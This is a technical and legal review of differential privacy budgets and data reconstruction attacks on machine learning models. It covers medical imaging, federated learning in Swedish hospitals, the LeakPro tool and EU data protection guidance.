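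Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give a rough formula for the resulting budget:

ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ)) / σ

where T is the number of steps and q is the chance that a given example joins a batch. Doubling the noise halves the budget, and training for four times as many steps doubles it.

### Epsilon and rho

Some recent work measures the budget with ρ instead, which comes from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For every order α above 1, the algorithm must satisfy

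D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than under the other. ρ is convenient for Gaussian noise because its values for successive steps add up. If every example takes part in every step, T steps give ρ = T/(2σ²), where σ is the noise multiplier, so 100 steps with σ = 10 give ρ = 0.5.

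A guarantee in ρ implies one in ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻⁵, a ρ of 1.05 gives an ε of 8, a common choice in machine learning research. For large budgets, the first term of the conversion dominates, so ε is close to ρ. For example, a ρ of 3,072 gives an ε of about 3,450.

### Why an image is harder to extract than one bit

Membership is a single bit, but an attacker who wants a whole image has to find thousands of values. Suppose the attacker has K equally likely candidates for the missing record and δ is zero. The chance of picking the right one is then at most

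e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

Balle and colleagues cite a limit of this form, and randomised response with K possible answers reaches it exactly. At ε = 8, an attacker choosing between two candidates can be right at most 99.97% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, as for a four-digit number plate, the limit is 23%, and with a trillion it is about 3 in a billion. In Cyffers's example, randomised response over 3,790 emoji gives the true one 75% of the time at an ε of about 9.3. For a yes-or-no question, an ε of 1.1 gives the true answer equally often.

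Attackers don't usually need an exact copy, so Balle and colleagues bound the chance of getting close. Let κ be the best chance of a close enough guess without seeing the model. If ρ is smaller than log(1/κ), then the chance of success after seeing it is at most

exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

Suppose the attacker knows only that a record of 3,072 values lies in a ball of radius 1, and a guess within 0.5 counts as a success. Then κ is 0.5^3,072 and log(1/κ) is about 2,129. At ρ = 1,000, the chance of success is below 1 in 10^91. Balle and colleagues conclude that when the attacker starts out this uncertain, a budget that grows more slowly than the number of values is enough to prevent reconstruction. But they didn't show that reconstruction becomes possible at larger budgets, so developers might still have been adding more noise than they needed.

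### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

Hayes and colleagues narrowed this gap for DP-SGD. They calculated the limit directly from the noise and the sampling rate, because converting to a general privacy budget first loses precision. They also designed an attack to test the limit. The attacker has a list of candidates, sees every noisy gradient and knows all the other records. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and scores each candidate by how well its gradient lines up with what is left. The attacker then picks the candidate with the highest total score over all steps.

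If every example takes part in every step and the candidates' gradients are unrelated, the right candidate's total averages TC², and the noise in it has a standard deviation of √T C²σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √T/σ, which equals √(2ρ). With 100 steps and a noise multiplier of 10, the ratio is 1, so a wrong candidate often has the highest total. At ρ = 50 the ratio is 10, and the right candidate almost always has the highest total when there are only a few to compare.

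In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, the attack's success rate was very close to the new limit. The earlier limit ruled out nothing at ε = 10 or 100. Hayes and colleagues also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. They compared training runs that all had ε = 4 and 100 steps. The attack picked the right candidate about 15% of the time when each example had a 1% chance of joining a batch, and about 32% of the time when the chance was 99%. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

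### A threshold near the dimension of the data

A list of candidates is a strong prior. For attackers without one, *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) gives limits on the squared error, but only for unbiased attacks, whose guesses are correct on average. The paper acknowledges that real attacks are unlikely to be unbiased, since they can use priors such as the smoothness of images.

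In September 2026, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, proved a limit for every attack and every training algorithm with budget ρ. If x is the missing record, with d values, and x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction, then

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/2πe) exp((2/d)(h(x′) − ρ))

The left side is the relative error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who ignores the model and guesses zero everywhere. On the right, x′ is the record rescaled so that its squared length averages d, and h is the differential entropy of x′, which measures how uncertain the attacker was beforehand. The proof assumes that the record is independent of the others, so it doesn't cover a photograph that has a near-duplicate in the training set.

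If the values are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, h(x′) is (d/2) log(2πe), and the limit reduces to

relative error ≥ exp(−2ρ/d)

The budget ρ caps the information that the model can carry about the record, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This averages to at most ρ/d nats for each of the record's d values, and one nat about a Gaussian value can cut its squared error by at most a factor of e². A record the size of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. At ρ = 1, the relative error for such a record is at least 0.999, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the record as a whole. At ρ = d, it is at least 0.135.

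To show that larger budgets can be dangerous, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues attacked linear regression with output perturbation, in which the developer adds noise to the weights after training. The attack extends the method for finding a missing point from a fitted line, but the attacker has only the noisy weights at which to compute the gradients of the known records and the weight penalty. The sum of these gradients is a multiple of the missing record plus noise. The noise in each of the record's d entries has a variance proportional to 1/ρ, relative to the record's squared length, so the relative error is at most a constant times d/ρ. The attacker still has to work out the record's sign and scale, which for an image means telling it from its negative and guessing its contrast.

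Together, the two results put the threshold for this kind of model near ρ = d. In the Gaussian case, the guaranteed error falls from 0.82 at ρ = d/10 to practically zero at ρ = 10d, so the change is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested the attack on models that distinguish photographs of elephants from photographs of pandas, with each image shrunk to between 12 and 12,288 values. At every resolution, the error fell at about the same ratio of ρ to d. They tested only fairly strong regularisation and tight clipping, the settings for which their theorem predicts that the attack will succeed.

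Nobody has proved a matching result for deep networks, but an experiment by Hayes and colleagues is consistent with one. They ran a gradient inversion attack on classifiers trained with DP-SGD, without giving the attacker a list of candidates. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, which have 784 values each, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

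### When the data have fewer dimensions than pixels

Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a photograph contains much less uncertainty than its number of pixels suggests. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues proved that if the records lie in a flat subspace of s dimensions, s replaces d in both results. An attacker who knows the subspace can project the noisy estimate onto it, which removes the noise in all other directions. The table gives the minimum relative error for Gaussian records of 3,072 values when they vary in every direction and when they vary in only 100 directions.

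| ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 3,072 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 168 | 0.937 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 1,215 | 0.521 | Below 0.001 |
| 3,072 | 3,448 | 0.135 | Below 0.001 |

An informed attacker can estimate the subspace from the other training images. When Cairney-Leeming and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, the error again depended mainly on ρ/s. With only ten dimensions, the reconstructions stopped improving even at large budgets, because so few dimensions can't represent a photograph well. Real photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, and the theorem doesn't cover curved ones. A developer therefore can't determine a safe budget from the image size.

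*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) estimates the uncertainty from a sample of images, which avoids having to choose a dimension. Its limit applies to DP-SGD and assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate update and knows the distribution the images come from. The error can be measured in pixels or with the perceptual score LPIPS. On four image datasets, the method could still guarantee some error at ε above 10, which an existing guideline classes as weak protection. The guarantee is an average over possible records, so an unusual person could be more exposed than it suggests.

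### What the noise costs

Hayes and colleagues found that private training lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.9% to 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer privately. Cyffers objects to this common practice because the public and private datasets often overlap, which makes private training look easier than it is. For private training on ImageNet itself, Cyffers cites an accuracy of 39.2% at ε = 8, compared with about 90% for the best non-private models. Cyffers also estimates that private language models are about five years behind non-private ones.

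Noise reduces accuracy most on small datasets, because each record has a larger share in training and needs more noise to hide it. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues trained private models on three medical datasets. The largest had over 1.3 million scans, and its classifier kept about 96% of its non-private score at ε = 8. The table gives the results for the other two, which had about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and 131 CT scans of livers. The lesion score is a correlation between predictions and correct answers, and the tumour score measures how well the predicted and real outlines overlap. A perfect model would score 100% on both.

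| ε | Lesion score | Highest possible risk, lesions | Tumour score | Highest possible risk, livers | Images recovered in a simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The highest possible risk is the theoretical limit for an attacker who already has the target image and only needs to match it to the model. The tumour model is useless at the privacy budgets that keep this risk low. This is a serious problem for medicine because most medical algorithms approved in the US were trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, according to Ziller and colleagues in an earlier version of their paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023).

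### The dispute over very large budgets

Ziller and colleagues think the worst-case attacker is irrelevant in practice, because someone who already has the images has little reason to attack the model. They instead simulated an active server that inserts extra layers at the front of the network and sets the batch size to one, but knows nothing about the images beyond their dimensions. The server recovered every image when training used no noise, and none at ε = 10⁹. At that setting, models for the two smaller datasets were about as accurate as models trained without noise. They conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

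Even at a privacy budget of ε = 10⁹, the noise can overwhelm an image. In a simple attack of this type, the gradient is a copy of the image, which clipping shrinks to length C. When the attacker scales it back up, the noise in each pixel is about σ√d times a typical pixel value, where σ is the noise multiplier and d is the number of values in the image. For the lesion photographs, σ was 0.02 at this budget. On a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the noise would be almost eight times a typical pixel value.

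Such an attacker could use a prior to remove much of the noise. Some of the same researchers later tested this in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024). They say that assuming an attacker has no prior is overly optimistic for images. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, and started it from the noisy copy instead of from pure noise. The prior made a large difference, especially when the generator's training images resembled the target. At some budgets the model couldn't restore the details of a face but still revealed general attributes of the person. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that a diffusion model improved reconstructions from noisy gradients, though more noise still made them worse.

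Ziller and colleagues' test may also understate the risk because it scored each image by its best single reconstruction, while training uses each image many times. An attacker who could tell which updates came from the same image could average them, and averaging 100 would cut the noise to a tenth. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget, since future attacks may do better. At ε = 10⁹, no proof rules out accurate reconstruction, because the budget is thousands of times the dimension of the image. A budget of a few hundred is also large by the usual standards, but it can provably prevent accurate reconstruction of a high-dimensional record.

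Cyffers defends large budgets on different grounds. Developers who find ε hard to interpret may turn to methods with no guarantee, such as checking a model only against known attacks, and a new attack can break those methods. Cyffers wants anyone who claims privacy without differential privacy to justify the claim, and thinks developers should pay more attention to what a budget covers than to its exact value. For example, Apple's first deployment advertised a small budget but allowed an ε of 16 per day, so the total soon became too large to mean much.

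In federated learning, the budget also depends on who the attacker is. If n participants each add enough noise for a budget of ε against the server, the combined model has a budget of roughly ε/√n against outsiders. With 100 participants, a budget of 50 against the server becomes about 5 for the published model. The smaller budget applies to the server only if it can't see each participant's update, for instance because they use secure aggregation.

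### Secrets with few possible values

An image's dimension doesn't protect a secret with only two possible values. Suppose an attacker has a patient's scan and wants to know whether the training data labelled it as diseased. The two candidate records differ only in the label, so the attacker needs one bit, as in membership inference. Balle and colleagues' limit stops applying to such a secret at ρ = log 2, about 0.69.

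With Gaussian noise, if changing the label moves the model's output as far as the budget allows, the attacker can guess the label correctly 76% of the time at ρ = 1, 99% at ρ = 10 and almost always at ρ = 100. But at ρ = 100, an attacker reconstructing a Gaussian record of 3,072 values would still have a relative error of at least 0.937, so a developer who checked only the reconstruction error would wrongly conclude that the record was safe.

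Ziller and colleagues consider membership inference of little practical relevance, and recommend smaller budgets where membership does need protection. Their view is reasonable for a social network with a public member list, but not for a study of a rare disease. Balle and colleagues also proved a partial converse to their limit. An algorithm that reliably prevents attackers from telling any two candidate records apart must be differentially private, with a budget that depends on how reliably it does so. Protecting every possible yes-or-no secret is therefore about as demanding as protecting membership.

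For such secrets, *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes that practitioners first decide how confident an attacker may become and then convert this into ε. When δ is zero, an informed attacker's odds can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. If 1% of patients have a disease, the attacker starts with odds of 1 to 99 that any given patient has it. To keep the attacker's confidence at or below 5% (odds of 1 to 19), e^ε can be at most 99/19, so ε can be at most about 1.65. At ε = 8, the attacker's confidence could rise from 1% to 97%. Ziller and colleagues' lesion classifier was still far below its ordinary accuracy at ε = 8, so a hospital with a small dataset may be unable to protect diagnoses this strictly and still train a useful model.

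## How likely an attack must be to count in practice and law

A hospital that can't add enough noise to rule out every attack has to decide which attacks it may ignore. Security researchers often assume the strongest attacker they can describe. Under European data protection law, however, an attack counts if somebody is reasonably likely to use it, which depends on who holds the updates or weights and what else they have.

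### Who holds the updates and weights

When thousands of phones take part in each training round, only the server can single out one phone's update, unless secure aggregation hides it. Phone owners usually can't tell whether their updates have that protection.

Hospital federations are much smaller. Two that have described their set-up, the multiple sclerosis project and the Swedish project on heart failure patients, let the server see each site's weights. In the Swedish project, both hospitals sent their weights to a central server that combined them, according to *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report by the privacy authority IMY. IMY mentioned differential privacy only as something to explore later.

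A more recent Swedish plan, *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), would examine secure aggregation and differential privacy, though its technical work would use only synthetic data. The proposal requests guidance on secure aggregation because the partial results may count as encrypted personal data. In *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* (2026), AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, discusses federated learning as a way for health regions to analyse incident reports together while sharing only weights and gradients. These reports contain free text, which DAGER could recover word for word from a participant's gradient under the right conditions.

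A published model goes to an unknown number of people, and its developer can't take it back.

### Attacks outside research

Researchers produced the published reconstructions in experiments, usually with data they already held. None of the attack papers discussed so far documents an intruder reconstructing training data from a system in use. AI Sweden's *When will an AI model reveal your sensitive data?* (2024) similarly describes leakage as seen mainly in laboratory-like conditions that often favour the attacker.

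Research papers don't systematically record real attacks, though, and a real attack could easily leave no trace. A passive server analyses updates it was entitled to receive, and somebody who downloads a model can attack it on their own computer. Even a complete lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried. Estimates of the risk have to rely mostly on experiments.

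### The Swedish heart failure project

IMY, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, examined the heart failure project in autumn 2022 as its first regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator advises on a new project. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, supported by AI Sweden, wanted to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The pilot used no real patient data, so IMY assessed what would happen if the project did use it.

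Each hospital would train on tabular records with variables such as sex, age and length of stay. IMY had to decide whether exchanging weights through the server would give each hospital access to the other's patient data.

IMY considered two attacks by one hospital on the other. Both use the trained shared model and the attacker's own patient records. In the membership inference attack, the hospital feeds real and invented records into the shared model and trains a second model to tell them apart by the outputs. It then uses that second model to judge which other records were probably in the training data. In the model inversion attack, the hospital adjusts an invented record until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty, and treats the result as a likely training record.

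The reasoning behind the second attack is weak. The shared model predicts readmission, not whether a patient was in its training data, so it can produce a high-confidence prediction for a patient who never existed. Many real patients in the training data didn't return to hospital, and the attack would favour records unlike theirs.

Valadi and colleagues describe IMY's finding as one about gradient inversion, but the two attacks that IMY named were membership inference and model inversion. Gradient inversion might have made its case stronger. In a federation of two, each hospital can work out the other's weights from the combined ones. If the server takes a simple average,

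w_B = 2w_average − w_A

so if hospital A sent 0.6 for some weight and got back 0.5, hospital B must have sent 0.4. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the sum is all that hospital A needs. Hospital A also knows the weights that B started from and the settings they agreed on. It is therefore in much the same position as a passive server with a multi-step update. Whether it could have reconstructed any records from that update is unclear, and IMY cited no test of any attack on the model.

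The hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. In its English summary, IMY called obtaining the other party's data "possible, albeit cumbersome". Because IMY couldn't rule this out, it treated the exchange of weights as a disclosure of personal data.

That classification created a legal problem because patient data in Sweden is generally secret, and a public authority needs support in law to disclose secret data to another authority. IMY didn't assess whether any exception applied. It thought each hospital probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, and it didn't prohibit the project. It also said that its conclusion need not hold for other forms of federated learning. It suggested looking into simpler models, less training, and differential privacy to improve protection.

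### From possibility to measurement

The hospitals did not extend the project. In *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* (June 2023), Brännvall, Linge and Östman tested two possible remedies on standard machine learning models. They found homomorphic encryption promising, but the results for differential privacy were less conclusive. Encryption can hide each hospital's weights from the server, but a hospital that receives the shared model in usable form can still try the attacks that IMY described, which start from that model.

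AI Sweden thought the underlying problem was that there was no way to assess how likely a model is to leak its training data. In November 2023 it started LeakPro, a project to build software that measures this. Region Halland, Sahlgrenska, the drug company AstraZeneca, the research institute RISE, and the companies Scaleout and Syndata joined the project, and IMY took part in its legal reference group. Markus Lingman of Region Halland complained that subjective terms like "reasonable risk" gave health care providers little help.

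LeakPro runs privacy attacks on trained models, synthetic data and federated learning, where the attacker can be the server or a participant. Its users can add a defence and run the attacks again. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, funded the project with almost 10 million kronor. According to its project summary, *LEAKPRO*, the project ended in November 2025 with an open-source tool and four scientific publications. Scaleout includes the tool in its offering, and Syndata has used it in collaboration with IMY.

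Most of the partners want to share models or help others do so, so they have an interest in low risk estimates. This matters because a test with weak attacks makes any model look safe. Publishing the code reduces the problem because outsiders can add stronger attacks. Valadi and colleagues released their attack code through LeakPro.

A second phase has 13.8 million kronor and runs until November 2027, according to Vinnova's *LEAKPRO II*. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026), the new version will estimate the impact of a leak as well as its probability. An estimate of probability alone would not distinguish a leaked diagnosis from a leaked length of stay. The project also aims to connect its measurements to legal and auditing standards, according to the same article.

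Valadi and colleagues write that Sweden's regulatory posture has shifted, but they cite a government inquiry, not IMY. In its instructions to that inquiry, *Integritetsbevarande metoder för en mer datadriven och samverkande förvaltning* (2025), the government presented privacy-preserving methods as a way to share data and develop AI. The inquiry published its report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning*, in 2026.

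The evidence that IMY itself has changed is weaker. It has worked with people who measure leakage, and it has run a sandbox on synthetic data. According to *LeakPro* (Forsgren and Brännvall, 2026), the lesson of that sandbox was that synthetic data can support data protection but isn't automatically anonymous and needs leakage testing before use. This suggests that IMY now expects organisations to measure the risk, which is compatible with its 2023 conclusion.

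### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the methods that the holder of the information or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. According to the EU's Court of Justice, a method doesn't count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality. The likelihood may be insignificant because the method is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law.

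The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which exists to make national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, extended this reasoning to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that such a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood of extracting their personal data from the weights and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are insignificant.

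The EDPB allows the amount of testing to depend on who can reach the model. A published model may need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The EDPB lists reconstruction among the attacks a developer might test, but warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters. One reason to do so is that the success of reconstruction depended on a similar ratio in experiments by Iurada and colleagues. If an authority can't confirm from a developer's records that a model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

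The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch #1/2025* on federated learning in June 2025. The paper describes the technique as mitigating privacy risks because the raw data stays with the participants. This is true even if the weights reveal something, but it doesn't settle whether the weights are personal data.

### Anonymous for one recipient, personal for another

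In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, open for comment until 30 October. Under the draft, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts don't identify anyone by themselves, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's instructions, the answer for both would depend on whether the hospital could identify them.

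The European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR itself in November 2025. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change.

In the draft, the EDPB says that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from running existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to reduce both further. It considers finding the additional information an attack needs a greater obstacle. By this standard, a couple of weeks of specialist work is unlikely to count as disproportionate effort, but collecting every training record except one often would.

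The EDPB also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, since motives are hard to assess and can change. The Swedish hospitals' point that an attack would require intent would therefore carry little weight. The fact that both are public authorities bound by law could help them more, because the draft generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contract between the hospitals would not count as a legal prohibition, though it could support technical protections.

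An attack can count even if it identifies only one person, because the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. This is close to the precautionary view. But the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. In the EDPB's example, somebody infers salaries from a dataset and gets one employee's right, but can only guess which one, so the EDPB doesn't consider the attack effective. An attack that certifies its reconstructions, like the one by Diana and colleagues, could therefore matter more in law than one that recovers the same records mixed with false ones.

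The EDPB also distinguishes what a model reveals about a person from what it reveals about people in general. One way is to check whether the inference works equally well with and without the person's data. If it does, the information doesn't come from that data. Differential privacy relies on the same comparison. A typical face that a generator would produce whatever the training set contained would not count, even if it resembled somebody in the set.

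It is uncertain whether the Swedish project would now get a different answer. Each hospital would already have the shared model and its own patient records, so the additional information would be easy to obtain. The draft also says that transferred data is personal if nobody can rule out that the recipient has means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. However, a recovered row such as "woman, 68, three days" would have to single out a patient for the hospital that recovered it, and IMY treated the recovered values as personal data without examining whether they would. With good results from leakage tests and a clear legal prohibition on attacks, the hospitals could reasonably argue that the weights they receive from each other are anonymous. Without tests, IMY could easily reach the same conclusion as before.

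### One model, two answers

Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression model to 1,000 patients' records and adds no noise. An attacker who has 999 of the records can calculate the last one exactly, so the model fails the security test no matter who receives it. Under the draft guidelines, the result depends on the recipient. The table applies the guidelines to four holders of the same weights, assuming that no easier attack works.

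| Who has the weights | What matters | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | It has all the records | Personal data |
| A contractor following the hospital's instructions | The hospital's perspective applies | Personal data |
| An independent research institute | It has none of the records and no likely way to get them | Anonymous |
| Anyone, after publication | A former employee might have an old copy of the database | Personal data, unless the hospital can show that this is very unlikely |

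The weights become personal data for the institute too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to somebody who can identify a patient. A leak of the hospital's records could have the same effect. The hospital keeps its own duties either way. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting personal data must tell the people concerned who the recipients will be, even if those recipients can't identify anyone.

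Developers who don't want to assess each recipient may use the EDPB's "simplified approach", which ignores differences in recipients' access, knowledge and resources. This resembles the security convention, but it doesn't have to assume an attacker who knows every other record. It makes developers less likely to mistake personal data for anonymous data, but sometimes leads them to protect data that is already anonymous. It isn't an alternative legal standard, and a third party can't use it to prove that a developer has broken the law.

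A strong guarantee against an informed attacker also covers recipients who know less, so it should normally satisfy the legal test, although a model may pass that test without one. The guarantee must also protect what the law protects. The EDPB treats all the data about one person as a single record, while a developer may calculate the privacy budget for a single image. If a patient has five scans, each with a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 0, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 10. A limit on reconstructing whole scans also may not prevent someone from inferring a diagnosis.

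An assessment of each recipient can also be wrong because the developer doesn't know what information exists elsewhere. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, considers a hospital that gives an independent institute genome sequences without names. A patient might still be identifiable through a relative's genetic data, which neither the hospital nor the institute holds. Chatzitheodorou notes that the draft doesn't yet address this case. The institute might obtain a relative's data elsewhere, so keeping the sequences away from relatives wouldn't solve the problem.
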